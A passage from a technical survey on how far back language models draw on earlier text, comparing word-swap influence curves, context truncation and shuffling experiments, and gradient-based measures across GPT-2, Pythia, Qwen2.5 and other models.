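| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 0.58 | Xiang |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 0.55 | Xiang |

All the exponents are below 1, so these models have no fixed mass distance over the range tested either. The small differences between the models probably mean little. Xiang averaged the readings over windows of 16 tokens, and assigning each window to its last token instead of its centre raised the exponents by 0.05 to 0.10.

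The two studies also average differently. Skrill and Norman-Haignere take the absolute size of each change first, so every change adds to the curve. Xiang first averages the changes over the eight continuations, so changes in opposite directions cancel, leaving the part of the effect that stays the same whatever text follows. When Xiang averaged the squared changes instead, which is closer to the GPT-2 method, the range of exponents in layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57, close to the GPT-2 median.

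Some of the long tail in a word-swap curve probably consists of changes whose direction depends on the text between the swapped word and the point of measurement. These changes are real, but they may be of little use to the model as a record of the earlier word. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simple linear classifier could no longer detect a one-character change in the prompt after 512 tokens.

### Choices that affect the curve

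Skrill and Norman-Haignere report that their findings did not depend on how they chose the replacement words. In their experiments on sentence boundaries, they selected replacements by how far the new word's embedding was from the original's, and probable replacements gave similar results. In other studies, the choice did affect the size of the disturbance. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared random replacements in GPT-2 with those selected by HotFlip, a gradient method that looks for the most damaging replacements. At the same rate of replacement, the HotFlip words disrupted the hidden states more. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found smaller shifts in BERT, which reads in both directions, when the new word was closer in meaning to the old one.

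If a random word has twice the effect of a probable one at every distance, dividing each curve by its value at distance zero makes them identical. The normalised curves differ only if one effect fades faster than the other. Xiang's comparison of prompts suggests that the size of a disturbance has little influence on how fast its effect fades. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences. But it was 0.59 for paraphrases, so the kind of difference can matter. This might also hold for single words, so a near-synonym and a random word could give different tails.

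Normalisation is harder to avoid, because raw changes differ in scale from layer to layer. In BERT, a small replacement causes larger shifts in deeper layers, except in the last one. Without some correction, later layers would seem more sensitive at every distance. But dividing by the value at distance zero makes the result depend on how strongly a unit responds to the current word. Suppose a swap changes a unit in layer 4 by 4.0 at the swapped word and by 0.2 fifty words later, and changes a unit in layer 10 by 1.0 and 0.2. At distance 50, the normalised values are 0.05 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second, although the distant word has the same effect on both. A higher curve in later layers may therefore mean more influence from distant words, or less from the current one. Publishing the value at distance zero alongside each curve would help to distinguish the two. Many sparse features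 are also inactive at most positions, so their value at distance zero may be tiny or zero, and dividing by it then makes little sense.

Removing the punctuation prevented GPT-2 from using full stops to find the ends of sentences, but it also produced 600-word strings unlike most of the model's training text. In *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) measured how much the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B depend on text beyond the nearest few words. With punctuation in place, words before the current sentence contributed much less than words within it. This difference nearly disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark. A curve from unpunctuated text may therefore overstate the influence of earlier sentences in ordinary prose. The evidence is mixed, because Skrill and Norman-Haignere still found an effect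 of sentence boundaries on units in the later layers without any punctuation.

### Rare large effects

Each point on an influence curve is an average over many swaps, and very different patterns can have the same average. The worked curve is at about 0.014 at distance 300. A unit that changes by 1.4% of its usual response after every swap would produce this value, and so would a unit that responds fully to one swap in 70 and not at all to the other 69. The second pattern is more useful for a model that has to retain a character's name across several pages. Hutchins and colleagues' results on proper names suggest that such cases occur.

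The shape of the curve can mislead in the same way. A power-law average does not require that any single word's influence follows a power law. Suppose that each word's influence fades exponentially, but at its own rate $\lambda$. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard family of curves for positive quantities), the average is exactly the power law in the fitted formula:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda\Delta}\;\frac{\lambda^{a-1}e^{-\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda=(\Delta+1)^{-a} .$$

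With $a=0.5$, half of the words would lose half their influence within about three positions. About 11% would fade by less than 1% per position, and these words would supply 84% of the average influence at distance 100. Such a unit would lose the influence of most words almost at once and keep that of a few for a long time, yet its curve would be identical to that of a unit that keeps a faint trace of every word. The averages in the GPT-2 study cannot distinguish these two cases. Researchers would need the spread of the changes at each distance, for example the number of swaps that produce a change above a given size.

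### Do changes in units matter for predictions?

Liu and Ding object more generally that the word-swap procedure measures thousands of internal units, some of which may contribute nothing to what the model does. A unit can change after a swap without affecting the prediction, because later layers don't use it or other units offset the change. Influence on a unit is therefore weaker evidence than influence on behaviour, and a long tail in the curves does not establish that the model uses distant words.

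As an alternative, Liu and Ding compare the model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from only the last few words. The gap between the two also shrank roughly as a power law as they increased the number of words from 1 to 20, and they report consistent results for larger models and longer texts. The similar shape is encouraging, but 20 words is a short range for distinguishing a power law from other slow declines. Unlike swapping, comparing predictions cannot show which layer or unit retains information about a distant word.

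## Cutting off or replacing the distant context

Researchers can remove or replace everything beyond a certain distance to find out how many recent tokens a model needs for nearly the same result. This can reveal information that they would miss by swapping one earlier word and keeping the rest of the text the same. For example, if a character's name occurs both 300 and 400 tokens back, swapping one occurrence may change little because the other is still there, while deleting both may change the next prediction completely.

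### The shortest sufficient context

The basic test compares two runs of a model. The first uses the full text $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and the second only its last $n$ tokens. Let $f$ be whatever the researchers read at the final position, such as the state of a layer or the predicted probabilities for the next token, and let $d$ measure the difference between two readings. The shortest sufficient context for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

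$$n^*(\varepsilon)=\min\bigl\{n:\ d\bigl(f(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_t),\,f(x_1,\dots,x_t)\bigr)\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

Many studies compare losses instead. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a good prediction has a low loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an increase of 0.01 in average loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

The tolerance can affect the result more than the model does. Here are two made-up cases, one where the difference shrinks exponentially as the context grows and one where it shrinks as a power law.

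| Tolerance | Sufficient context if the difference is $e^{-0.1n}$ | Sufficient context if the difference is $n^{-0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 23 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 0.05 | about 30 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 0.01 | about 46 tokens | 10,000 tokens |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter doubles the effective context length in the exponential case and multiplies it by 100 in the other, so an effective context length means little unless the tolerance is also given.

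### Order and identity of distant words

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on LSTM language models trained on Wall Street Journal articles or on Wikipedia, cutting the context at test time to lengths from 5 to 1,000 tokens. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at 150 tokens on the newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 200 tokens for LSTMs. Changing the model size or other training settings affected prediction quality but hardly changed this length. The figure is an average over words; predicting words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text required only the last 50 tokens, while predicting rarer words required more than 200.

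The researchers then altered the distant text instead of deleting it. Shuffling all the words beyond the 50 most recent had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random text from the training set did. They concluded that an LSTM retains a rough record of which words occurred far back, and therefore of the topic, but not of the word order.

A model that has never met shuffled or shortened text may do badly on it for two reasons. Useful information is missing, and the input is unfamiliar. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and treated their losses as upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed the second reason by training a new model for every kind of change. All their models had the GPT-2 architecture and learned from Wikipedia. For a change $g$ to a block of 512 distant tokens, they computed the share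 of useful information that the change removes,

$$\mathcal A(g)=\frac{L_g-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}},$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the block intact, $L_g$ the loss with the block changed, and $L_{\text{none}}$ the loss without it. A value of 0 means that the change does no harm, and 1 means that it is as bad as deleting the block.

| Change to the distant block | Information lost, first 256 tokens after the block | Information lost, next 256 tokens |
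|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups throughout | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words within three-word groups | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before the block | 55% | 69% |

Word order in distant text did matter to these transformers, mainly the order of neighbouring words. According to the abstract, shuffling within sentences removes less than 15% of the information at both ranges, but the results give 35% to 55% for the further tokens, depending on the type of shuffle. Keeping only the nouns preserved most of the information for the nearer tokens and improved predictions for the further ones. Replacing the distant context with earlier text from the same article lost more than half of the information (last row), so topic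 alone is a poor substitute.

These percentages are shares of a small gain, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Losing 84% of that gain therefore raises perplexity by roughly 3%. Retraining shows what a model could learn to extract from altered text, whereas the LSTM experiments show how an existing model responds to it. The two studies also differ in architecture and data, so they do not establish that transformers make more use of distant word order than LSTMs do.

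### How much context each prediction needs

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, tested every context length from 1 to 1,023 tokens on eight English documents, using the smallest GPT-2, the larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in average loss came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, reported only minor increases in perplexity when transformers used the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512, though what counts as minor is again a matter of judgment.

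The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, while the probabilities of all the other candidates may shift unnoticed. Cífka and Liutkus therefore also compared the whole prediction from the last $c$ tokens, $p^{(c)}$, with the prediction from the longest context, $p^{\text{max}}$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathcal D_c=\sum_i p_i^{\text{max}}\log\frac{p_i^{\text{max}}}{p_i^{(c)}} .$$

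A token's importance score is the drop in $\mathcal D_c$ when the context grows to include that token. In one passage where the model had to predict the word "birds", the word "owl" had a high score even though it appeared several lines earlier. The score measures only what a token contributes beyond the text after it, so the earlier "owl" would probably have scored much lower if the word had appeared again in the next line. On average, the size of the scores fell roughly as a power law with distance.

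*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much recent context newer models need to confidently predict the correct next token, which meant giving it a probability at least 0.2 higher than any other token. For LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, tested on documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases.

The sample includes only tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently from the full text. This favours short contexts, because harder tokens may depend more on distant information. The search also stops at the first length that works, even if a slightly longer context would give a different answer.

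The context lengths needed in the remaining cases had a long tail. In long documents, the number of predictions that needed a context of length $\ell$ fell roughly as $\ell^{-b}$, with $b$ between 1.5 and 2. The average context needed would therefore keep growing with document length, like the 90% mass distance of a slow power law, although most predictions would still need fewer than 100 tokens.

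Vakilian and colleagues repeated the search, this time comparing whole predictions by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the short-context and full-context probabilities. With natural logarithms, this distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.83 for predictions with no token in common. When they allowed a distance of up to 0.2, short contexts still dominated, though less strongly. At 0.1, the sufficient lengths were spread much more evenly, and many predictions, mainly from the shorter documents, needed nearly the whole text.

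*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that in three long-context models, doubling the context from starting lengths of 2,000 tokens or more lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings, and raised it on fewer. But this count includes every decrease, however small, so it can be high even if few tokens need the extra text.

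Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, apply a far stricter criterion, which they take from an earlier measure called LongPPL. They use Llama-3.1-8B to score each token in 32,000-token samples of government reports twice, once with the full context ($\ell^{\text{full}}$) and once with a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens ($\ell^{\text{chunk}}$). A token depends on distant text if

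$$\ell^{\text{full}}<2\quad\text{and}\quad \ell^{\text{chunk}}-\ell^{\text{full}}>2 .$$

To qualify, a token had to have a probability above 13.5% when the model saw the full text, and that probability had to be more than seven times what it was without the distant part. Only 1.42% of tokens qualified.

The few tokens that depend on distant text barely affect the average loss. If removing that text raises the loss by 2 nats on 1.42% of tokens, the average loss rises by 0.028 nats and perplexity by about 3%. A researcher who tolerates a 5% rise in perplexity would conclude that the model does not need text beyond the local chunk, although it fails on those tokens without it.

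Qiao and colleagues then measured the loss of other models on this subset alone. The loss kept falling as they trained the models on more long text, so how well a model uses distant context also depends on its training. Because the subset depends on Llama-3.1-8B, it leaves out any distant dependence that this model has not learned.

The useful part of the distant text can be small. In small-scale experiments, *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) compared models trained on contexts of 64 and 128 tokens. Adding a few selected earlier tokens to a short context gave nearly the same loss as using the whole longer context.

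### Changes in internal states

A model's predictions can stay the same while its internal states change. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, measured such changes by shuffling distant text. For each later token $i$, they compared its state $h_i$ with its state $h_i'$ after the shuffle, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. In some layers, the states of unrelated tokens also point in similar directions, so they subtracted that baseline:

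$$\text{score}=\operatorname{mean}_i\cos(h_i,h_i')-\operatorname{mean}_{i\ne j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

A similarity of 0.95 gives a score of 0.65 if the baseline is 0.3, but −0.04 if the baseline is 0.99. A lower score means the arrangement of the distant text has more effect.

Sun and Hsieh trained six models with about 500 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on books. In most of the models, the score dropped sharply only when the shuffled region came close to the tokens being tested. Recurrent models and a transformer with ALiBi depended mostly on nearby text, while hybrids of recurrence and attention encoded more of the whole context. Shuffling keeps every word in the text, so the score doesn't measure any influence that depends only on which words occurred.

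Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, truncated the input to a model and examined the effect on its internal states. They studied HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer that represents speech as one vector for every 20 milliseconds. HuBERT has no causal mask, so they kept a window of sound on both sides of the moment of interest. They measured how far each state was from its value when the model received the full recording, and trained a simple classifier to recognise speech sounds from the states.

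With a 2-second window, the classifier did about as well as with the whole recording, whichever layer it used. The states came close to their original values only with a 4-second window. Sound between 1 and 2 seconds away therefore still changed the states, but it hardly affected which speech sound the classifier recognised.

The distances between states suggested that effective context grows from layer to layer, but the classifier's errors showed this less clearly. Meng and colleagues also used a second method, based on gradients, and found that the share of influence from outside the current moment increased from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off. Two similar speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, showed the same pattern.

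They also ran HuBERT on a moving window with 0.4 seconds of upcoming sound. With all the past sound, the classifier's error rate was 12.5%, compared with 11.9% for complete recordings. Limiting the past to 2 seconds raised it to 13.7%. The researchers consider this a small loss, but it means 15% more errors than with complete recordings, so a stricter tolerance would give a longer effective context. The recordings lasted less than 8 seconds on average, so they could contain little of the long-range dependence found in text.

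### Average and worst-case influence

*End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (Sheriff, 2026) measures how the average effect of distant text compares with its largest effects in MDLM, a masked diffusion model. MDLM generates text by filling in hidden tokens, several at a time and in any order, using visible tokens on both sides. It has 12 layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and a context of 1,024 tokens.

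In each test, Sheriff hid one target token and a random selection of the others. The next step was to replace every visible token more than $d$ positions from the target with a token from an unrelated text and compare the model's two predictions for the target. The difference was the total variation distance,

$$\frac12\sum_i|p_i-p_i'| ,$$

which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two predictions have no token in common. Sheriff ran 1,000 tests for each combination of nine distances, from 1 to 64 tokens, and three proportions of visible tokens.

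The average effect fell approximately exponentially. The fitted rates imply that it halved about every 18 tokens at first and about every 56 further out. But the 95th percentile fell only from 0.999 at distance 1 to 0.722 at distance 64, so in one test out of 20, replacing everything beyond 64 tokens still moved at least 72% of the probability.

Both results can hold because nearby text contains enough information for most predictions, while a few depend heavily on distant text. A word-swap curve can hide these rare large effects because it shows averages.

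Text also repeats itself, which further shortens the average reach. Sheriff points out that the statistical dependence between two distant tokens declines only as a power law if nothing between them is known. With the surrounding text visible, the average influence on MDLM's predictions declined much faster with distance, probably because nearby text already contains much of the same information. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) gives direct evidence of this redundancy in the Routing Transformer, a model designed for long texts. Deleting distant occurrences of a word made that word harder to predict only if it had not also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens.

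Sheriff's measurements leave the shape of the decline uncertain. An exponential fitted the averages slightly better than a power law, but the longest distance tested was 64 tokens, too short to rule out the slow tails found by swapping words in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The unrelated text may also exaggerate the measured influence, since it can point the model to a wrong topic. MDLM may also depend more on distant text than a model that can use every preceding token, because some of the nearby tokens are hidden from it.

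### Influence and usefulness

A large change in a state or prediction shows that distant text has an effect, but the effect can be harmful. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, shuffling the distant text gave a slightly lower perplexity than leaving it intact. Qiao and colleagues found that 25.20% of tokens were well predicted with the full context but had an even lower loss without the distant part. Many of these differences may be tiny, since any decrease in loss met the criterion.

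Sun and Hsieh found a case in which stronger influence from distant text accompanied worse predictions. They tested a transformer with rotary encodings, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, on sequences of 4,000 tokens. They tried more than 40 values of the base, the number that sets how fast the encodings rotate. As they raised the base, perplexity and the influence of distant text both fell at first, then both rose. Some versions of the model had the same perplexity but differed widely in how much distant text influenced them and in how well they retrieved facts hidden in a long text. All the tests used sequences longer than those in training, so the pattern may not hold within the training length.

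Distant text can also have too little influence. Vakilian and colleagues compared each prediction from the full text with one from the last 32 tokens. Where the two differed enough, the researchers boosted the tokens whose probability was at least 0.05 higher with the full text. On questions about stories, this increased Qwen2-7B's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, from 33.6 to 38.5. The model had already extracted relevant information from the distant text but gave it too little weight in its output.

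### Side effects of cutting the text

Deleting distant text also changes the positions of the remaining tokens if the shortened text is run on its own, because its first token moves to position 1 and the rest shift with it. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so its states would change even if the deleted text had no influence. Rotary models are less sensitive to this shift because position affects their attention scores only through the distance between tokens.

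Vakilian and colleagues supply the full text and mask attention to the distant part, which keeps the original positions. The mask has to block attention from all the recent tokens, not just the last one. Otherwise, distant information reaches the other recent tokens in the lower layers, and the last token gets it by attending to them.

Masking the distant context also hides the first token, which is often an attention sink. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and 20% to recent ones. Hiding the first token then multiplies all the recent weights by five, which can change the head's output drastically even though no relevant content was removed. Keeping the first token, or the first few, visible in both runs avoids this. The problem is smaller when the model runs on a shortened text instead, because the new first token usually becomes the sink.

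A cut can also leave text that starts mid-sentence. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this is acceptable for models such as GPT-2, because these models were trained on fixed-length chunks that begin at arbitrary points in a document. For models whose training data was prepared differently, they suggest some additional training on randomly shifted text. Researchers can also compare cuts within sentences with cuts at sentence boundaries.

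| Treatment of the distant text | Positions of recent tokens | Attention sink | What is unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it and run the rest alone | Shifted | New first token usually takes over | Abrupt opening |
| Mask attention to it | Kept | Lost unless the first token stays visible | Missing stretch of text |
| Replace it with unrelated text | Kept | Kept | Sudden change of topic |
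| Shuffle it | Kept | Kept | Scrambled word order |

Replacing the distant text avoids the shift in token positions and the loss of the attention sink that cutting it off causes, but the result can depend on the replacement text. Repeating the test with several replacement texts shows how much of the change comes from that choice. Retraining the model on altered text, as O'Connor and Andreas did, makes the test input similar to the training data. However, this helps little in studying individual components, because a neuron or head in the retrained model may not have the same function as the one with the same number in the original.

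## Gradients from later positions back to earlier tokens

Replacing a word and running the model once more shows the effect on every later position. Gradients work in the opposite direction. A single backward pass (the calculation also used in training) from one component at one position gives that component's sensitivity to every earlier token. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an embedding, whereas replacing a word is a large change.

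### From a derivative to an influence curve

Let $x_s$ be the embedding of the token at position $s$, and $h_t$ the vector that we read at a later position $t$, such as the residual stream after layer 6. The Jacobian block

$$J_{t,s}=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s}$$

contains the derivative of every coordinate of $h_t$ with respect to every coordinate of $x_s$. In the smallest GPT-2, that makes 768 × 768, or about 590,000 numbers for one pair of positions. If we move $x_s$ by a small vector $\delta$, then $h_t$ changes by approximately $J_{t,s}\,\delta$.

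A norm reduces each block to a single number. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the expected squared change in $h_t$ is $\varepsilon^2\lVert J_{t,s}\rVert_F^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the embedding. The norm is therefore proportional to the typical effect of a small random change. Averaging over all pairs of positions at the same distance gives an influence curve for a text of $T$ tokens:

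$$\theta_J(\Delta)=\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{t=\Delta+1}^{T}\lVert J_{t,\,t-\Delta}\rVert_F .$$

As with word swaps, researchers can average this over many texts and divide it by its value at distance zero. For a single neuron or sparse feature, the block has one row, so its norm is the length of the gradient.

The derivative can also start from the model's output. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) choose a direction $v$ in the final hidden state and measure $\lVert v^{\mathsf T}J_{t,s}\rVert$, which is proportional to the largest shift along $v$ that a small change in $x_s$ can cause. If $v$ is the vector the model uses to score the word "Paris", the norm measures how sensitive that word's score is to $x_s$. Both ends of the derivative can also lie inside the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports exact Jacobians from the middle block to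 the last block, one token ahead, for four models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-14B.

### Cost and random projections

One backward pass gives one row of $J_{t,s}$ for every $s$. Computing the full blocks for a single position $t$ therefore takes one pass for each of the $d$ coordinates of $h_t$, and covering every position in a 1,024-token text takes about 786,000 passes in the smallest GPT-2. Storing the derivatives between all layers as well is infeasible. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) puts the number of entries at $(L\cdot N\cdot d)^2$ for $L$ layers and $N$ tokens, which is about 90 trillion for the same text.

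Random projections reduce the cost because the norm requires much less information than the full block. Let $z$ be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z^{\mathsf T}J\rVert^2=\mathbb E\,\bigl[z^{\mathsf T}JJ^{\mathsf T}z\bigr]=\operatorname{tr}(JJ^{\mathsf T})=\lVert J\rVert_F^2 .$$

A single backward pass from the random combination $z\cdot h_t$ gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm for every earlier token. Averaging several passes makes this estimate, known as Hutchinson's estimator, more accurate. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with recurrent models using eight projections at each of 128 sampled positions, or 1,024 passes per document.

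Eight projections can give a rough estimate for an individual block. With Gaussian projections, the error in the squared norm is typically about 50% if nearly all of the block's effect lies in one direction, and about 5% if it spreads evenly over 100 directions. Averaging over many positions reduces the error.

A cheaper substitute requires only one pass per position. It differentiates the log-probability of the token that actually came next. If $y$ is a vector with a 1 for that token and zeros elsewhere, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $J_{t,s}$ now the Jacobian of the scores from which the model computes them, the gradient is

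$$(y-p)^{\mathsf T}J_{t,s} .$$

The entries of $y-p$ shrink as the model becomes more confident in the right token. When the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, no entry is larger than 0.01, however much the prediction depends on earlier text. A plain average of the gradients would therefore mostly reflect the positions where the model predicted badly. Maiorca and colleagues avoid this by scaling the gradients at each position to sum to one before averaging.

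### The cumulative gradient plot

Chi and colleagues used the same scaling in 2022 for their measurements of windowed attention and ALiBi. They took the gradient $g_m$ of the next-token prediction with respect to the embedding at each position $m$, and computed

$$s_m=\frac{\lVert g_m\rVert}{\sum_{n=1}^{L}\lVert g_n\rVert},\qquad c_m=\sum_{n=m}^{L}s_n .$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the total gradient from the token at position $m$, and $c_m$ is the combined share of all tokens from position $m$ to the end of the text. A plot of $c_m$ against $m$ rises from right to left until it reaches 1 at the first token, and its steepness at each position is $s_m$. The curve is flat where tokens have almost no influence, slopes in a straight line where they have equal influence, and jumps where a single token has a lot.

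In this plot, the effective field ends where $c_m$ passes 0.99. (The printed formula takes the smallest $m$ with $c_m>0.99$, which would always be the first token, so the count has to run backward from the end.)

The aim was to explain why some models fail on texts longer than their training texts. Each model in this table was trained on 512-token texts, then predicted the same final tokens of scientific papers from contexts of different lengths.

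| Model | Effective field | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 1,024 tokens | Perplexity, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 100 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Window of 120 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| Window of 160 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Window of 320 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |
| ALiBi, slopes 8 times steeper | 768 | 5.76 | 7.15 | 7.15 |
| ALiBi, standard slopes | 2,048 | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
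| ALiBi, slopes 64 times gentler | 2,048 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that these models can handle longer texts if the training length covers the effective field. The windowed models fit this rule well. ALiBi fits it less well. The standard version has an effective field of 2,048 tokens, the whole test text, yet its perplexity rises by only 7%. With a window of 120, the field is much smaller, but perplexity rises by 31%. The 99% threshold may be part of the reason. It marks where the last percent of the gradient lies, so two models with the same field can have very different shares of the gradient beyond token 512.

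Retraining the models at longer lengths gave stronger evidence. When the researchers doubled the training length to 1,024 tokens for the model with a window of 160, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. They also trained the ALiBi model with the gentlest slopes at a length of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity still rose from 4.4 at 2,048 tokens to 6.2 at 4,096, although this was far below the earlier 96 and the researchers report that the retraining fixed the model.

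The plots also showed a failure that perplexity alone could not explain. In a model with the original sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector for each position to the embedding, the curve for the 2,048th token jumped at the 512th token. When the researchers trained the model on 128-token texts, the jump moved to the 128th token. The model had apparently overfitted to the last position in its training texts.

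The training length does not always have to cover the effective field. Chi and colleagues designed an encoding called Sandwich, which penalises attention roughly in proportion to the logarithm of distance. Only about 60% of its gradient fell on the most recent 512 tokens, the training length, but perplexity improved from 5.27 at 512 tokens to 5.02 at 2,048. They argue that because the penalty hardly changes at long distances, the model learns in training to average over many distant tokens and can average over more of them when the input is longer. A large gradient from beyond the training length can therefore accompany either better or much worse predictions.

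### Regular languages and natural text

The follow-up paper *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023) shows the same plot for tasks with known dependencies. One is parity, in which a model must determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every bit is equally important. Parity is a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

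RegularGPT combines tokens within small chunks, then combines the chunks in the next layer with the same weights, and repeats this until the top layer covers the whole input. Trained on 40-bit strings, it solved parity perfectly on strings of 41 to 500 bits, while an ordinary transformer did little better than guessing. The cumulative gradient formed a slanted line across the whole input, as expected if every bit has the same influence.

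On natural text, RegularGPT's curve rose mainly over the most recent tokens, much like that of a model with windowed attention. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that predicting natural text mostly requires local context. Training clearly affects reach here, since the same general design produced both patterns. But part of the local pattern may come from the design, because the version that did best on natural text had chunks of 128 tokens, and the residual stream gives the most recent chunk a direct path to the output.

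Liu and colleagues give another example of reach depending on the data, in which LLaMA-3.2 1B continues series of numbers. For a chaotic system whose patterns recur, the numbers that most influenced the model's confidence were in earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, early numbers had less influence than recent ones. These are individual examples rather than averages, but they show how a single curve for a model can obscure differences between texts.

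### A power law with a constant

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (June 2026) describes gradient measurements on several Pythia models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The study borrows the Green's function from differential equations, where it gives the response at one point to a disturbance at another. Fast methods for solving such equations often treat strong interactions between neighbours in detail and the many weak long-range ones on a coarser grid. The researchers wanted to know whether influence in a language model also separates into strong short-range and weak long-range parts.

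They computed the sensitivity of the next-token prediction to each earlier embedding, took the median at each distance $r$, and divided by the value at distance zero. Over the range they measured, this formula fitted much better than an exponential:

$$\overline G(r)\approx\gamma+\beta\,(r+1)^{-p} .$$

The exponent $p$ was about 0.7 to 0.9, usually between 0.8 and 0.9. The pattern appeared on both Project Gutenberg books and Wikipedia articles.

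Shuffling the tokens destroyed the syntax and made predictions very poor, but the curve kept its power-law shape. Randomly initialised models did not have this shape. The models therefore learn the decline in training, but its shape does not depend on the input being grammatical. This is consistent with the models weighting tokens by distance, which they may have learned from the statistics of ordinary text.

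The constant $\gamma$ is the level that the curve approaches at long distances. If it is positive, every distant token has at least that much median influence relative to the current token. As an illustration, suppose $\gamma=0.01$, $\beta=0.99$ and $p=0.85$ (only the exponent is based on the study). The power-law part is about 0.020 at distance 100 and 0.003 at distance 1,000, where the constant accounts for most of the influence. The constant contributes about 44% of the summed influence over the first 1,000 tokens and about 83% over the first 10,000. For longer texts, the total grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, and the 90% mass distance approaches 90% of that length.

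Such a floor probably changes with context length. If it came from a head that spreads its attention evenly, each of $N$ tokens would receive a share of $1/N$, so $\gamma$ would halve when the text doubled in length. A constant fitted to the tested lengths may therefore not hold far beyond them.

The constant also makes exponents harder to compare. Between distances 10 and 1,000, the illustrative curve falls as much overall as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.53. That is within the range of 0.51 to 0.66 found with word swaps in the last layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The higher exponents in the Green-function study may therefore reflect the formula more than a faster decline.

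Maiorca and colleagues used the one-pass method to obtain a second set of gradient curves, mostly from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Influence again declined as a power law, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, and it declined more slowly in larger models. Between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from more than 512 tokens back. The recurrent models Mamba and RWKV showed the same kind of decline. In Mamba, where each layer's memory decays exponentially, a mixture of decay rates could produce this decline, as in the earlier example with gamma-distributed rates.

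The Green-function study uses medians, which are even less sensitive to rare strong effects than averages are. If 5% of token pairs at distance 500 had a hundred times the usual sensitivity, the median would barely move. A curve of medians would therefore not show rare strong effects like those Sheriff measured in MDLM.

### Saturation

All these curves depend on the assumption that the effect of a small change in an embedding gives some information about the effect of replacing the word. This assumption fails most clearly when a component is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input don't change its output.

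Suppose an attention head divides its weight between a distant token and a recent one. If $z$ is the difference between their scores, the distant token's weight is

$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{da}{dz}=a(1-a) .$$

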